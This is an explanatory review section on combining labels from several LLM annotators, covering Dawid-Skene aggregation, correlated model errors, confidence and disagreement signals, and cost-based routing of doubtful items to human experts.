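A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, instead estimates how reliable each annotator is, and it needs no reference labels. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix: how often the annotator gives each label when the true label is yes, and when it is no. It then recalculates the probability of each label for every item, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The probability that an item's true label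 is *k* is proportional to:

(share of items with label *k*) × (chance of annotator 1's label if *k* is true) × (chance of annotator 2's label if *k* is true) × …

Suppose yes and no are equally common, A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. A says yes, while B and C say no. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for no, so yes has an 80% chance of being right, although it lost the vote.

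Dawid-Skene can help a lot when its assumptions hold. In a simulation reported in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three annotators had different error rates for different classes. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting.

Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark for checking company accounts, points out that MACE and GLAD, two popular extensions of the method, rely on the same assumption, and that LLMs with shared training data violate it.

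Suppose annotator A is right 75% of the time and annotators B and C are each right 70% of the time, but C always gives the same label as B. A labels an item "yes", and B and C label it "no". Combining the three labels as if they were independent gives "no" a 64% probability. Counting B and C as one annotator, since C adds no information, gives "yes" a 56% probability. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a similar case with three LLM annotators, in which assuming independence selects the wrong label even with the correct error rate for each annotator.

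In practice the method also has to estimate those rates, which makes the problem worse. Because B and C never disagree, the data are best explained by assuming that neither is ever wrong. A would then get an estimated accuracy of 60%, even though it is the best of the three.

With only two annotators, the method can't determine the error rates, because many combinations of rates fit the same data. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two LLM classifiers but sets the starting values from 400 human labels.

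### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% of the time on the other (349 models). If they had chosen wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Shared errors also distort scores when one model judges another, because the judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

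Besides exam questions, Kim and colleagues studied an annotation task in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself, because a careless human rating makes every model deviate in the same direction.

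Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such correlations do to a vote. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

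effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With *k* = 9 judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same label on 319 items. That label was right on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29. If the models' errors were independent, it would have been right on 99.99%. Majority voting matched the reference on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and 70.7% for Dawid-Skene. On two related datasets, the best single model beat majority voting by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but choosing that model requires reference labels.

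Some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings of items on which people disagreed. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. The prompt may also have contributed, because it named the three labels without defining them. Overuse of "contradiction" accounted for about half of the confusions on items that all nine models got wrong. A codebook that defines the labels might prevent some of this. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46.

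Mixing models from different families is worth doing, but it doesn't make their votes independent. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. However, on a dataset that checks whether answers follow instructions, Yang and colleagues found that small models from the same family were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat an error than a model from another family.

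Human annotators share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten of them are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these datasets. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, but coders who trained together probably share more errors. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, the coders all seemed to apply the English language arts code too narrowly.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if the questions had four options, 15 random guessers would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. It is therefore doubtful that the 98.4% is a sign that the group "knows" the answer, as the paper suggests.

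The reliability of unanimous labels also depends on the task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 classify code samples in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*. When all three models agreed, they were right 99.1% of the time about whether the code was JavaScript, but only 83.6% of the time when they had to invent a category for code that fitted none of the existing ones. Both figures may be too high, because the developers who wrote the reference labels could use AI tools.

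### Asking one model many times

Repeated runs of one model are the extreme case of related judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025, since revised), Zhang and Martinez measured how closely related such runs are. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times under three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

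On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two judgments of the same item by the same model ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula above, ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten runs to 20 would raise the equivalent number of independent judgments from 1.116 to 1.123. This may be why taking the majority of five reasoned answers added less than a point in Tseng and colleagues' expert tasks.

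Zhang and Martinez then tested what happens when a researcher uses the repeated judgments to estimate a model's error rates without reference labels. The usual tool is a latent-class model, a relative of Dawid-Skene, which treats the true label as hidden and uses only the number of positive judgments out of ten. If the judgments were independent, a judge that was right 80% of the time would often split 8 to 2 or 7 to 3. Real models mostly gave ten identical answers, so a latent-class model that assumes independence estimates that the judge is almost perfect.

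It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate (how often the judge accepts a wrong answer) never contained the true value, though they should have in about 40 of the 42 combinations.

Zhang and Martinez's remedy gives each item its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution. This allows for a judge that accepts one wrong answer nearly every time and another almost never. It adds one parameter, the correlation between judgments of the same item, which takes at least five judgments per item to estimate reliably. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the new intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 cases.

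The intervals were also about 12 times as wide, spanning 53 percentage points on average. That width reflects real uncertainty, but it leaves the error rate largely unknown. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, even the improved method estimated the total error rate at only about 6% when it was actually 25%. The method also needs a judge that accepts right answers clearly more often than wrong ones. When the difference was below 20 points, it ranked items no better than chance. Zhang and Martinez recommend checking that difference on a small labelled sample before using the method.

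### Letting models discuss their labels

Human coders often settle disagreements by talking, and Tseng and colleagues tried the same with LLMs on their five expert datasets. Three models labelled each item separately. If they disagreed, each received the others' labels and reasons and labelled the item again. This continued for at most two rounds, and then a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. Agreement rose to nearly perfect on every dataset, and fewer than ten items remained unsettled. Accuracy also rose, and was higher than with a simple vote on the models' first answers.

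Tseng and colleagues set a ceiling on the gain by assuming that a discussion can't produce the right label if none of the three first answers contained it. Models might occasionally find a new answer during discussion, but the assumption seems reasonable for shared errors, since there is no disagreement to prompt a correction. The discussions fell short of this ceiling, so the models sometimes abandoned or outvoted a right answer that one of them had given.

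This was partly because the models responded very differently to criticism. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, sometimes even when they were right. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model may be overconfident, or may argue well enough to persuade the others to accept a wrong label, but they didn't test either explanation.

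The near-perfect agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. On FoDS, the court-opinion task, no model working alone had matched the experts on half of the items, so three models that nearly always agree must often agree on a wrong label. Anyone who uses discussion should keep the first-round labels, because the final ones are no longer independent.

### Allowing for a shared bias

Yang and colleagues' JABER model, from November 2026, addresses whether a project should pay for another check on an item that already has a label, given that both checks and wrong labels cost money. The project can accept the label, inspect it (ask another judge whether it is right), relabel the item from scratch, send it to arbitration for a final decision, or leave it unresolved.

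JABER jointly tracks whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is pushing the judges towards it. For example, judges comparing two answers might all favour the longer one. The table shows how often an inspection would approve the label, using values from an example in the paper.

| | No shared bias | Shared bias towards the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 73% | 95% |
| Label is wrong | 27% | 73% |

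A right label without bias and a wrong label with bias both pass inspection 73% of the time, so we can't tell them apart by running more inspections.

A method that ignores the bias treats each approval as independent evidence. With these values, an approval multiplies the odds that the label is right by 2.7, and a rejection divides them by 2.7. If the method starts with an 80% estimate that the label is right, but the label is wrong and the bias is active, a typical result of ten inspections is seven approvals and three rejections. That result would raise the estimate to 99.5%. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches 100% as inspections continue, whenever the bias causes a wrong label to pass more than half the time.

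Tracking both unknowns prevents this false certainty. If the bias had a 25% chance of being active at the start, JABER's confidence would level off at 92%. It would still favour the wrong label, but it would show that further inspections are useless and that a different kind of check may be worthwhile. In the same example, a newly assigned label would match the existing one 77% of the time if that label was right and unbiased, but only 40% of the time if it was wrong and biased.

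One test used the false claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The initial label, "refuted", was right. The researchers had planted a background text giving the date as 22 September, and both the inspection and the relabelling relied on it. JABER then gave the resulting wrong label a 76% chance of being right, but sent the item to arbitration anyway. The arbitrating model, which didn't have the planted text, looked up the evidence and restored the right label.

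#### Small gains in practice

In simulations, JABER reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked the two unknowns separately. On 40 factual claims checked by real models, it reduced the cost by 2.67%. Both versions got every label right, but JABER used 36 inspections instead of 58, which saved about 24 yuan per million claims. JABER did no better than a plan that fixed the order of the checks in advance, so adapting the order to each result brought no benefit. With lower penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER cost 19% more than the simpler version.

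The test on 40 claims also favoured the system, because the researchers created the shared bias themselves and shielded the arbitrator from it. A real project would have to guess which biases its judges share and how strong they are. The proof about false certainty is stronger than the case for using this particular system.

Yang and colleagues also analysed existing judgments with no planted bias. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons between answers, later judges supported 68.8% of the right initial choices and 68.5% of the wrong ones, so their support gave almost no indication of whether a choice was right. The second figure is rough because only 18 of the initial choices were wrong.

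On a dataset of search results, later judges helped find errors, supporting right labels 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Yet using their judgments to decide which labels to replace reduced the error rate by only 0.7 points compared with a fixed rule that kept the most common of four labels. The 95% interval ran from 1.1 points worse to 2.4 points better, so this was not a clear improvement. The replacement labels came from a system built on the small Llama-3-8B model and were wrong more often than the GPT-4o labels they replaced, so a stronger source of replacements might have given a better result.

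## Confidence and disagreement as signs of a difficult item

In a large project, experts can read only a fraction of the items, so the team has to guess which of the model's labels are wrong. It can base that guess on the model's confidence, whether the model repeats its label when asked again, and whether other models give the same label.

### What each signal costs and misses

| Signal | How to get it | Extra cost | Errors it misses |
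|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number or a word along with the label | A few more words per request | Mistakes the model is sure about |
| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gave to the label it wrote | Almost nothing, but not every provider supplies it | Mistakes with a high probability |
| Variation across runs | Repeat the same prompt | One full run per repeat | Mistakes the model repeats |
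| Variation across prompts | Change the wording, order or format and label again | One full run per version | Mistakes that survive the change |
| Disagreement between models | Use two or more models | One full run per model | Mistakes the models share |

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. One run of GPT-5.4 cost about $4.11. Asking for confidence as well added $0.56, while a second run would have doubled the cost. A run of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, cost only $0.24, so getting a second set of labels from it was cheaper than asking GPT-5.4 for its confidence.

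Asking for confidence can also change the labels. On average, it raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1.0 point. The request format also affects the confidence scores. When the models received the same tweets six per request instead of one, their average confidence in the offensive-language labels fell by 6.6 points, so scores from different formats aren't directly comparable. Asking about confidence separately, after the model has chosen its label, leaves the label unchanged but requires a second request.

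### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups labels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of labels in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model labels 100 items. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and labels 90% of those correctly, and it gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.75 and labels 60% of those correctly. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

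Sending doubtful items to experts depends instead on wrong labels getting lower confidence than right ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The next table compares two invented models that are each right on 80 of 100 items.

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
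|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1 |

A model's calibration doesn't determine whether its confidence is useful for choosing which labels to review. Model A's confidence is useless for this, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. An expert who checked Model B's 20 least confident labels would find all of its mistakes, even though the model is badly overconfident.

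Real models that are equally well calibrated can also differ in how well their confidence picks out unstable items. In Reiter and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 had the same calibration error (ECE 0.021) when predicting whether an offensive-language label would stay the same under a different task design. But GPT-4o-mini's confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for picking out the tweets whose labels changed, while GPT-5.4's had 0.93. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence can't replace a comparison of several designs. That seems right for estimating how common a label is, but their AUROC figures are more encouraging about using confidence to find unstable items.

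Calibration also depends on which label is treated as correct. Across all seven models, the expected calibration error (ECE) for offensive language was 0.050 when measured against the same model's label under another design, and 0.218 when measured against one human annotator's label. The stated confidence was much closer to the model's chance of agreeing with itself than with a person.

Calibration matters when a project uses the scores as probabilities, for example to estimate how many errors remain or to combine several models. *IFRS Compliance Verification* warns that overconfident models dominate a simple combination of scores. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's log-odds by a constant, but choosing the constant requires reference labels. For yes/no labels, the correction leaves the order of the items unchanged, so it can't help decide which to review first.

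### Stated confidence on one codebook

The five models in Liu and colleagues' study output a confidence score for each code they assigned to the educator messages. The relationship between confidence and agreement with the human coders varied widely.

| Model | Agreement with human coders as stated confidence rises |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Rises steadily from 17% in the lowest bin to 83% at 0.9 or above |
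| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 points higher at high confidence than at low, but uneven at the low end |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 points higher at high confidence than at low |
| GPT-4o | Rises from 27% to 64%, but the model never states more than 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly flat from 0.5 to 0.9, and clearly higher only above that |

Accepting only codes with a confidence above 0.9 would work reasonably well for Claude Opus, but it would send all of GPT-4o's codes to a person. A cut-off of 0.7 would be of little use for Gemini, because fewer than 9% of its codes fall below it and agreement is about the same on either side. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend first testing a model's confidence on the project's own codebook.

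A project could learn which codes are easy, such as grading, and which are hard without asking for confidence, but the scores also seem to provide information about individual messages. On 16 codes with middling agreement, the difference between high and low confidence still averaged 40 points.

These figures measure agreement with human coders, which is only a proxy for correctness. In the blind comparison, the expert preferred the models' codes about as often as the coders' codes. Some of the 17% of high-confidence Opus codes that the coders hadn't assigned are probably right, and some of the codes that Opus and the coders both assigned are probably wrong.

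A similar pattern appears in a very different task, comparing the plots of stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked people and GPT-5 which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third. GPT-5 agreed with the people 81% of the time overall, and 92.8% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The test had only 100 comparisons, so the 92.8% figure is rough.

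### Token probabilities and repeated runs

The meaning of token probabilities can change with the model's settings, even though they seem more objective than a confidence score the model writes itself. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models on maths and science questions with their reasoning mode on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. This may be because a long chain of reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the final probability is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning was sound.

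Reasoning also made repeated runs less informative. The models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. With reasoning on, this rate rose in all ten comparisons across five datasets and two model sizes. For the smaller model, it rose from 65% to 77% on a set of four-option science questions.

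Agreement across repeated runs can be a misleading guide to which model is more reliable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), students in a graduate course asked GPT-4.1 difficult science questions, repeating each one 50 times. At least 80% of the answers agreed on 77% of the question records, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, reached the same level of agreement on 59% of records and was wrong in 28% of those cases.

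Ding also compared three signals on 50 of these questions: repeated runs, stated confidence, and the model's judgment of whether its own answer was true. None was clearly better than the others. The questions came from exams rather than annotation tasks, and the same level of agreement would be more reassuring on an easier task.

Changing the prompt between runs reveals more disagreement than repeating it. Reiter and colleagues varied three things that researchers often choose without much thought: whether to ask about offensive language and hate speech together, whether to send tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether to ask for confidence. Median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design, 0.76 between runs of different designs, and 0.54 between the LLM labels and the majority label of human annotators. A project limited to two runs would do better to change the design for the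 second.

### Disagreement between models

On the educator messages, codes that more of the five models assigned were also more likely to have come from a human coder.

| Models that assigned the code | How often a human coder also assigned it |
|---|---|
| All five | 63.0% |
| Four | 48.5% |
| Three | 31.4% |
| Two | 22.4% |
| Only one | 12.2% |

The top figure, 63% for a unanimous vote, is close to what a second person would achieve, because the human coders didn't agree very often either. Their average overlap was 0.52, which means that two coders who assign equally many codes share roughly two thirds of them. The bottom row is more useful in practice, because codes that only one model assigns are easy to find and unlikely to match a human coder's.

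When annotators choose one label from many, a project needs a way to score how badly they disagree. He and colleagues use normalised vote entropy:

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *n*

Here *n* is the number of models, *p* is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all labels that received a vote. The score is 0 if all models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label.

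Suppose six models label a tutor's message. Three choose "giving a hint", two choose "prompting a correction" and one chooses "giving the answer". The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and their entropy is 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459. Dividing this by log₂ 6, which is 2.585, gives a score of 0.56.

| Votes of six models | Normalised vote entropy |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0 |
| 5, 1 | 0.25 |
| 3, 3 | 0.39 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.48 |
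| 3, 2, 1 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Entropy rises with the number of different labels, so a 4–1–1 vote scores higher than an even split between two labels, even though the 4–1–1 vote has a clear winner. This makes entropy useful for finding labels that models confuse with many others, but the winning label's share of the vote may be better for finding items whose majority label is doubtful.

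#### From doubtful items to doubtful labels

The same scores can show which labels in a codebook are hard to apply. For each label, He and colleagues averaged the entropy of the messages on which at least one model chose it, giving more weight to messages where more models did. They used six models from six providers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 6,595 messages without expert labels. "Revoicing" had the highest average entropy (0.64), and feedback that an answer is correct had the lowest (0.19).

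They then divided the 30 labels into three groups of ten and scored the models' combined labels on 4,032 other messages, which the two experts had labelled.

| Disagreement between models | Test messages | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,141 | 0.295 |
| Middle | 740 | 0.546 |
| Low | 2,151 | 0.660 |

So disagreement on one set of messages, measured without reference labels, predicted which labels the models would get wrong on another set. Rarity may explain part of this, since labels with high disagreement also tended to be rarer, and rare labels usually have a lower F1. It can't explain all of it, because the middle group had fewer test messages than the high group and still scored much better.

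Disagreement was also a sign of difficulty for individual messages. On 825 messages from an earlier stage of the project, the more three of these models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label generally was.

#### Which models to compare

He and colleagues first tried to get varied opinions from a single model by giving it personas based on each expert's doctoral thesis, but this had little effect. Labels from the same model with different personas, or none, agreed with a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90. Different models with the same persona agreed less, at about 0.48 to 0.64. Predictions also varied more between providers than between models from the same provider. More variation isn't automatically better, since an error-prone model would also add it, but disagreement can't identify difficult items if the models always agree.

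Annotation pipelines should also measure disagreement between the labels themselves. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) used the spread of four models' confidence scores as a sign of disagreement. That spread is zero when all four models report a confidence of 0.9, even if each chooses a different label.

Agreement between models can help decide whether a task suits LLMs. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) compared six models with human raters on ten tasks, such as judging whether a code summary was accurate. On tasks where the models agreed more with each other, they also tended to agree more with people. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and ten tasks from five datasets is a small sample.

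### Errors without a warning

If every model makes the same mistake with high confidence, the label looks fine on every signal in the first table. Reviewing the items with the most disagreement would miss the 29 items that Kohli's nine models all got wrong in the same way.

Omissions are even harder to notice, because a code that no model assigns has no confidence score and causes no disagreement among the models. In Liu and colleagues' study, 32% of the codes that human coders assigned did not appear in any of the five models' output.

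Comparing answers from different models catches some errors that a single model repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten tasks, including factual questions and translation. Comparing two answers from each of five small models identified wrong answers better than comparing ten answers from one model. The advantage was greatest where a model had been most consistent, because its repeated mistakes often differed from the other models' answers. But the method worked best on tasks with one correct answer, so the gain may be smaller for labels that depend on interpretation.

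*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a variant in which a second model reads the first one's answer and measures how improbable it is. This also works only if the second model doesn't share the first one's mistake. When Ding compared GPT and Claude models, the smaller ones chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

The only way to learn how many confident errors remain is to have experts label some items that raised no warning, chosen at random.

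### Hard for models or ambiguous to experts

When models disagree about an item, it may be difficult but have a right answer, or it may be one that competent experts would also disagree about. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from the annotator's lack of knowledge, and aleatoric when it comes from the item itself. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) gives an example of aleatoric uncertainty. An unidentified armed group's attack on a village fits the definition of violence against civilians but overlaps with that of a battle. A better model wouldn't necessarily settle which label applies.

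Ambiguous items divide models as well as people, so disagreement between models is not a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty in annotation. This is a problem for the approach of Hamidieh and colleagues, who roughly treat variation within one model as aleatoric and extra disagreement between models as epistemic. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among their 13 models as the chance that two random draws from the models' labels would differ. For yes/no labels this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models answering yes. In the seven studies where their three doctoral students agreed most, this chance averaged 0.075 on texts that the students labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them.

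A threefold difference is substantial, but even on the texts that divided the students, the average was slightly below 0.26, the value for an 11–2 vote among 13 models. Many ambiguous texts probably cause little or no disagreement among models.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports a weaker link for image classification, with a correlation of only 0.315 between disagreement among eight models and disagreement among people. All eight models agreed on 83.5% of the images, which ranged from images people also agreed on to some of those they disputed most. The study suggests that training on a single label per image gives a model no information about which images are ambiguous. LLMs are trained differently, so the result may not fully apply to them.

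A single model's probabilities are also an inconsistent sign of how much people agree on a label. *Beyond Hard Labels* measured how concentrated a model's probabilities were on one label, from 0 when all labels are equally likely to 1 when one has all the probability. On one dataset, people agreed more on texts where OpenAI's Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had more concentrated probabilities, but the link was weaker for Qwen3-32B. On a second dataset, the link was less consistent for all three models, although people agreed most on the texts with the highest concentration.

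Telling the two kinds of item apart therefore takes at least two experts, who label the same items without seeing each other's answers.

| | Experts agree with each other | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | Easy item, or a shared model error if the experts chose another label | Ambiguity that the models don't reveal |
| **Models disagree** | Hard for models | Probably ambiguous, or the codebook is unclear |

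If the experts agree, their label can replace the model's. If they disagree, it is better to ask both for their reasons than to have a third expert break the tie, which would hide the problem. Their reasons may reveal a rule missing from the codebook. If the reasons are sound and no rule is missing, it may be best to keep both labels.

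## Which items to give to the model and which to experts

Routing means deciding, for each item or label, whether the model or a person gives the final label. Confidence and disagreement can show which labels are doubtful, but how many of those to send to an expert also depends on how serious a wrong label would be, what the expert charges, and how much more often the expert would be right than the model.

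### When an expert's time is worth the price

Suppose the model's label for an item is wrong with probability *m* and an expert's label is wrong with probability *e*. A wrong label costs *L*, and the expert's time costs *c*. Keeping the model's label has an expected cost of *m* × *L*, and sending the item to an expert has an expected cost of *e* × *L* + *c*. Sending it is therefore cheaper when:

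(*m* − *e*) × *L* > *c*

An item should go to an expert when the expert's review is expected to save more in error costs than the expert's time costs. This depends on the difference between the model's chance of error, *m*, and the expert's, *e*, so a high *m* does not justify using an expert who would do no better.

Few research projects can estimate the cost of a wrong label, but a team with a fixed budget doesn't need to. It can rank items by (*m* − *e*) / *c* and send them to experts, highest first, until the money runs out. Dividing by *c* ranks a sentence that takes a minute to read above a conversation that takes twenty if *m* − *e* is the same for both.

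For example, a confidence score might sort 10,000 items into three groups, with experts right 95% of the time in each.

| Group | Items | Model is right | Model's errors | Experts' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6,000 | 97% | 180 | 300 |
| Middling | 2,500 | 85% | 375 | 125 |
| Doubtful | 1,500 | 60% | 600 | 75 |

Coverage is the share of items for which the model's label is final. The next table shows how coverage and errors change as experts take over more groups. The last two columns add the price of the experts' time, at $2 per item, to the cost of the errors.

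| Experts label | Coverage | Error rate among kept items | Errors in the dataset | Total cost at $10 per error | Total cost at $50 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 11.6% | 1,155 | $11,550 | $57,750 |
| Doubtful items | 85% | 6.5% | 630 | $9,300 | $34,500 |
| Doubtful and middling items | 60% | 3.0% | 380 | $11,800 | $27,000 |
| Everything | 0% | – | 500 | $25,000 | $45,000 |

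On doubtful items, an expert is 35 percentage points more accurate than the model, so paying an expert $2 per item is worthwhile if an error costs more than $5.71 (2 / 0.35). On middling items, the advantage is 10 points and the break-even cost is $20. Experts should therefore get only the doubtful items if an error costs $10, and the middling items as well if it costs $50.

Paying experts to label the clear items too would cost another $12,000 and add 120 errors. This assumes the model is more accurate than the experts on clear items, which is plausible if people make mistakes when they read thousands of them, but a project has to check it. If experts were right on 99% of the clear items, having them label those items would be worthwhile once an error cost more than $100.

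### When the experts are unsure too

Items that confuse a model often divide people too. If experts are right on only 70% of the doubtful items, sending both the doubtful and middling groups to experts leaves 755 errors instead of 380. Sending the 1,500 doubtful items then prevents 150 errors instead of 525, which raises the cost per prevented error from $5.71 to $20.

More experts can help if each item has a right answer and the experts err independently. A majority of three would be right 78.4% of the time, which would cut the errors in the doubtful group from 450 to 324. Getting two extra labels for every item would take 3,000 more expert labels, or about 24 for each error prevented. Getting a second label for every item and a third only where the first two differ would produce the same majority labels with 2,130 extra expert labels, or about 17 per error prevented.

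Voting is the wrong way to label an item that supports two readings. If 70% of competent experts read a message as a threat and 30% read it as a joke, adding more votes will make "threat" look more certain, and the final label will hide the disagreement. The project should instead record both labels and how many experts chose each. It should also stop counting the minority's labels as errors. By that standard, some of the 755 may not be errors.

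Most published routing methods are based only on the model's chance of error and treat the human label as correct, so they will send ambiguous items to a single person and accept that person's label.

### Routing item by item

Dividing a dataset's items between an LLM and people largely goes back to *CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which built on a 2021 method that ranked GPT-3's labels by their probability. The researchers prompted gpt-3.5-turbo with each item in seven ways, for example as an instruction, a true/false question and a multiple-choice question. The model labeled the items on which its seven answers agreed, and people labeled those with the most mixed answers. To evaluate the combined labels, the researchers trained a small classifier on them and measured its macro F1 on test data.

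The table gives that score for three of their six datasets, with the score for a random division of the work in brackets.

| Share labelled by the model | News topics | Paraphrases | Conversations that turn hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.2 | 83.4 | 71.3 |
| 20% | 88.4 (87.9) | 80.0 (78.6) | 66.5 (63.1) |
| 40% | 88.2 (85.8) | 79.8 (74.4) | 64.2 (54.5) |
| 60% | 87.4 (79.8) | 76.6 (70.3) | 62.6 (57.1) |
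| 80% | 84.0 (81.8) | 73.1 (65.8) | 56.2 (50.0) |
| 100% | 82.6 | 65.9 | 54.1 |

Routing beat random division throughout these three columns. On news topics, the model could take 40% of the items without loss. On hostile conversations, no share was safe, since giving the model even the 20% on which it was most consistent lowered the score by nearly five points. The safe shares are surely larger with current models, but routing can only save work if the model is reliable on some recognisable part of the data.

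*CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method, CoAnnotating, with GPT-4o mini on tasks that combine text and images. When people labelled 15% of the items in a set of disaster posts, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 83.6%. On a COVID-19 diagnosis task, where people labelled 5%, it rose only from 66.6% to 68.6%, while small classifiers trained on the same number of human labels reached 93% to 95%. When a model does poorly across a whole task, expert labels may therefore be more useful for training a classifier than for correcting the model's labels. CoAnnotating did better on a task about whether an image supports a sentence, scoring 82.5% against 66% to 69% for the classifiers.

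CrowdAgent combines LLMs, small classifiers and people in rounds. On the disaster posts it used three rounds of human labels, each covering 5% of the items, and each round raised accuracy by 2.7 to 2.9 points. More than half of the items it sent to people must therefore have had a wrong label. The three rounds accounted for $8.10 of the $12.43 total, even though the workers were crowdworkers, not experts.

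#### ACT and its budget rule

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model call to find doubtful labels. GPT-4o first labels each item. A "criticizer", which can be GPT-4o again or another model, then reads the item with its label and estimates the probability that the label is wrong. People review the items with the highest estimates until the budget runs out.

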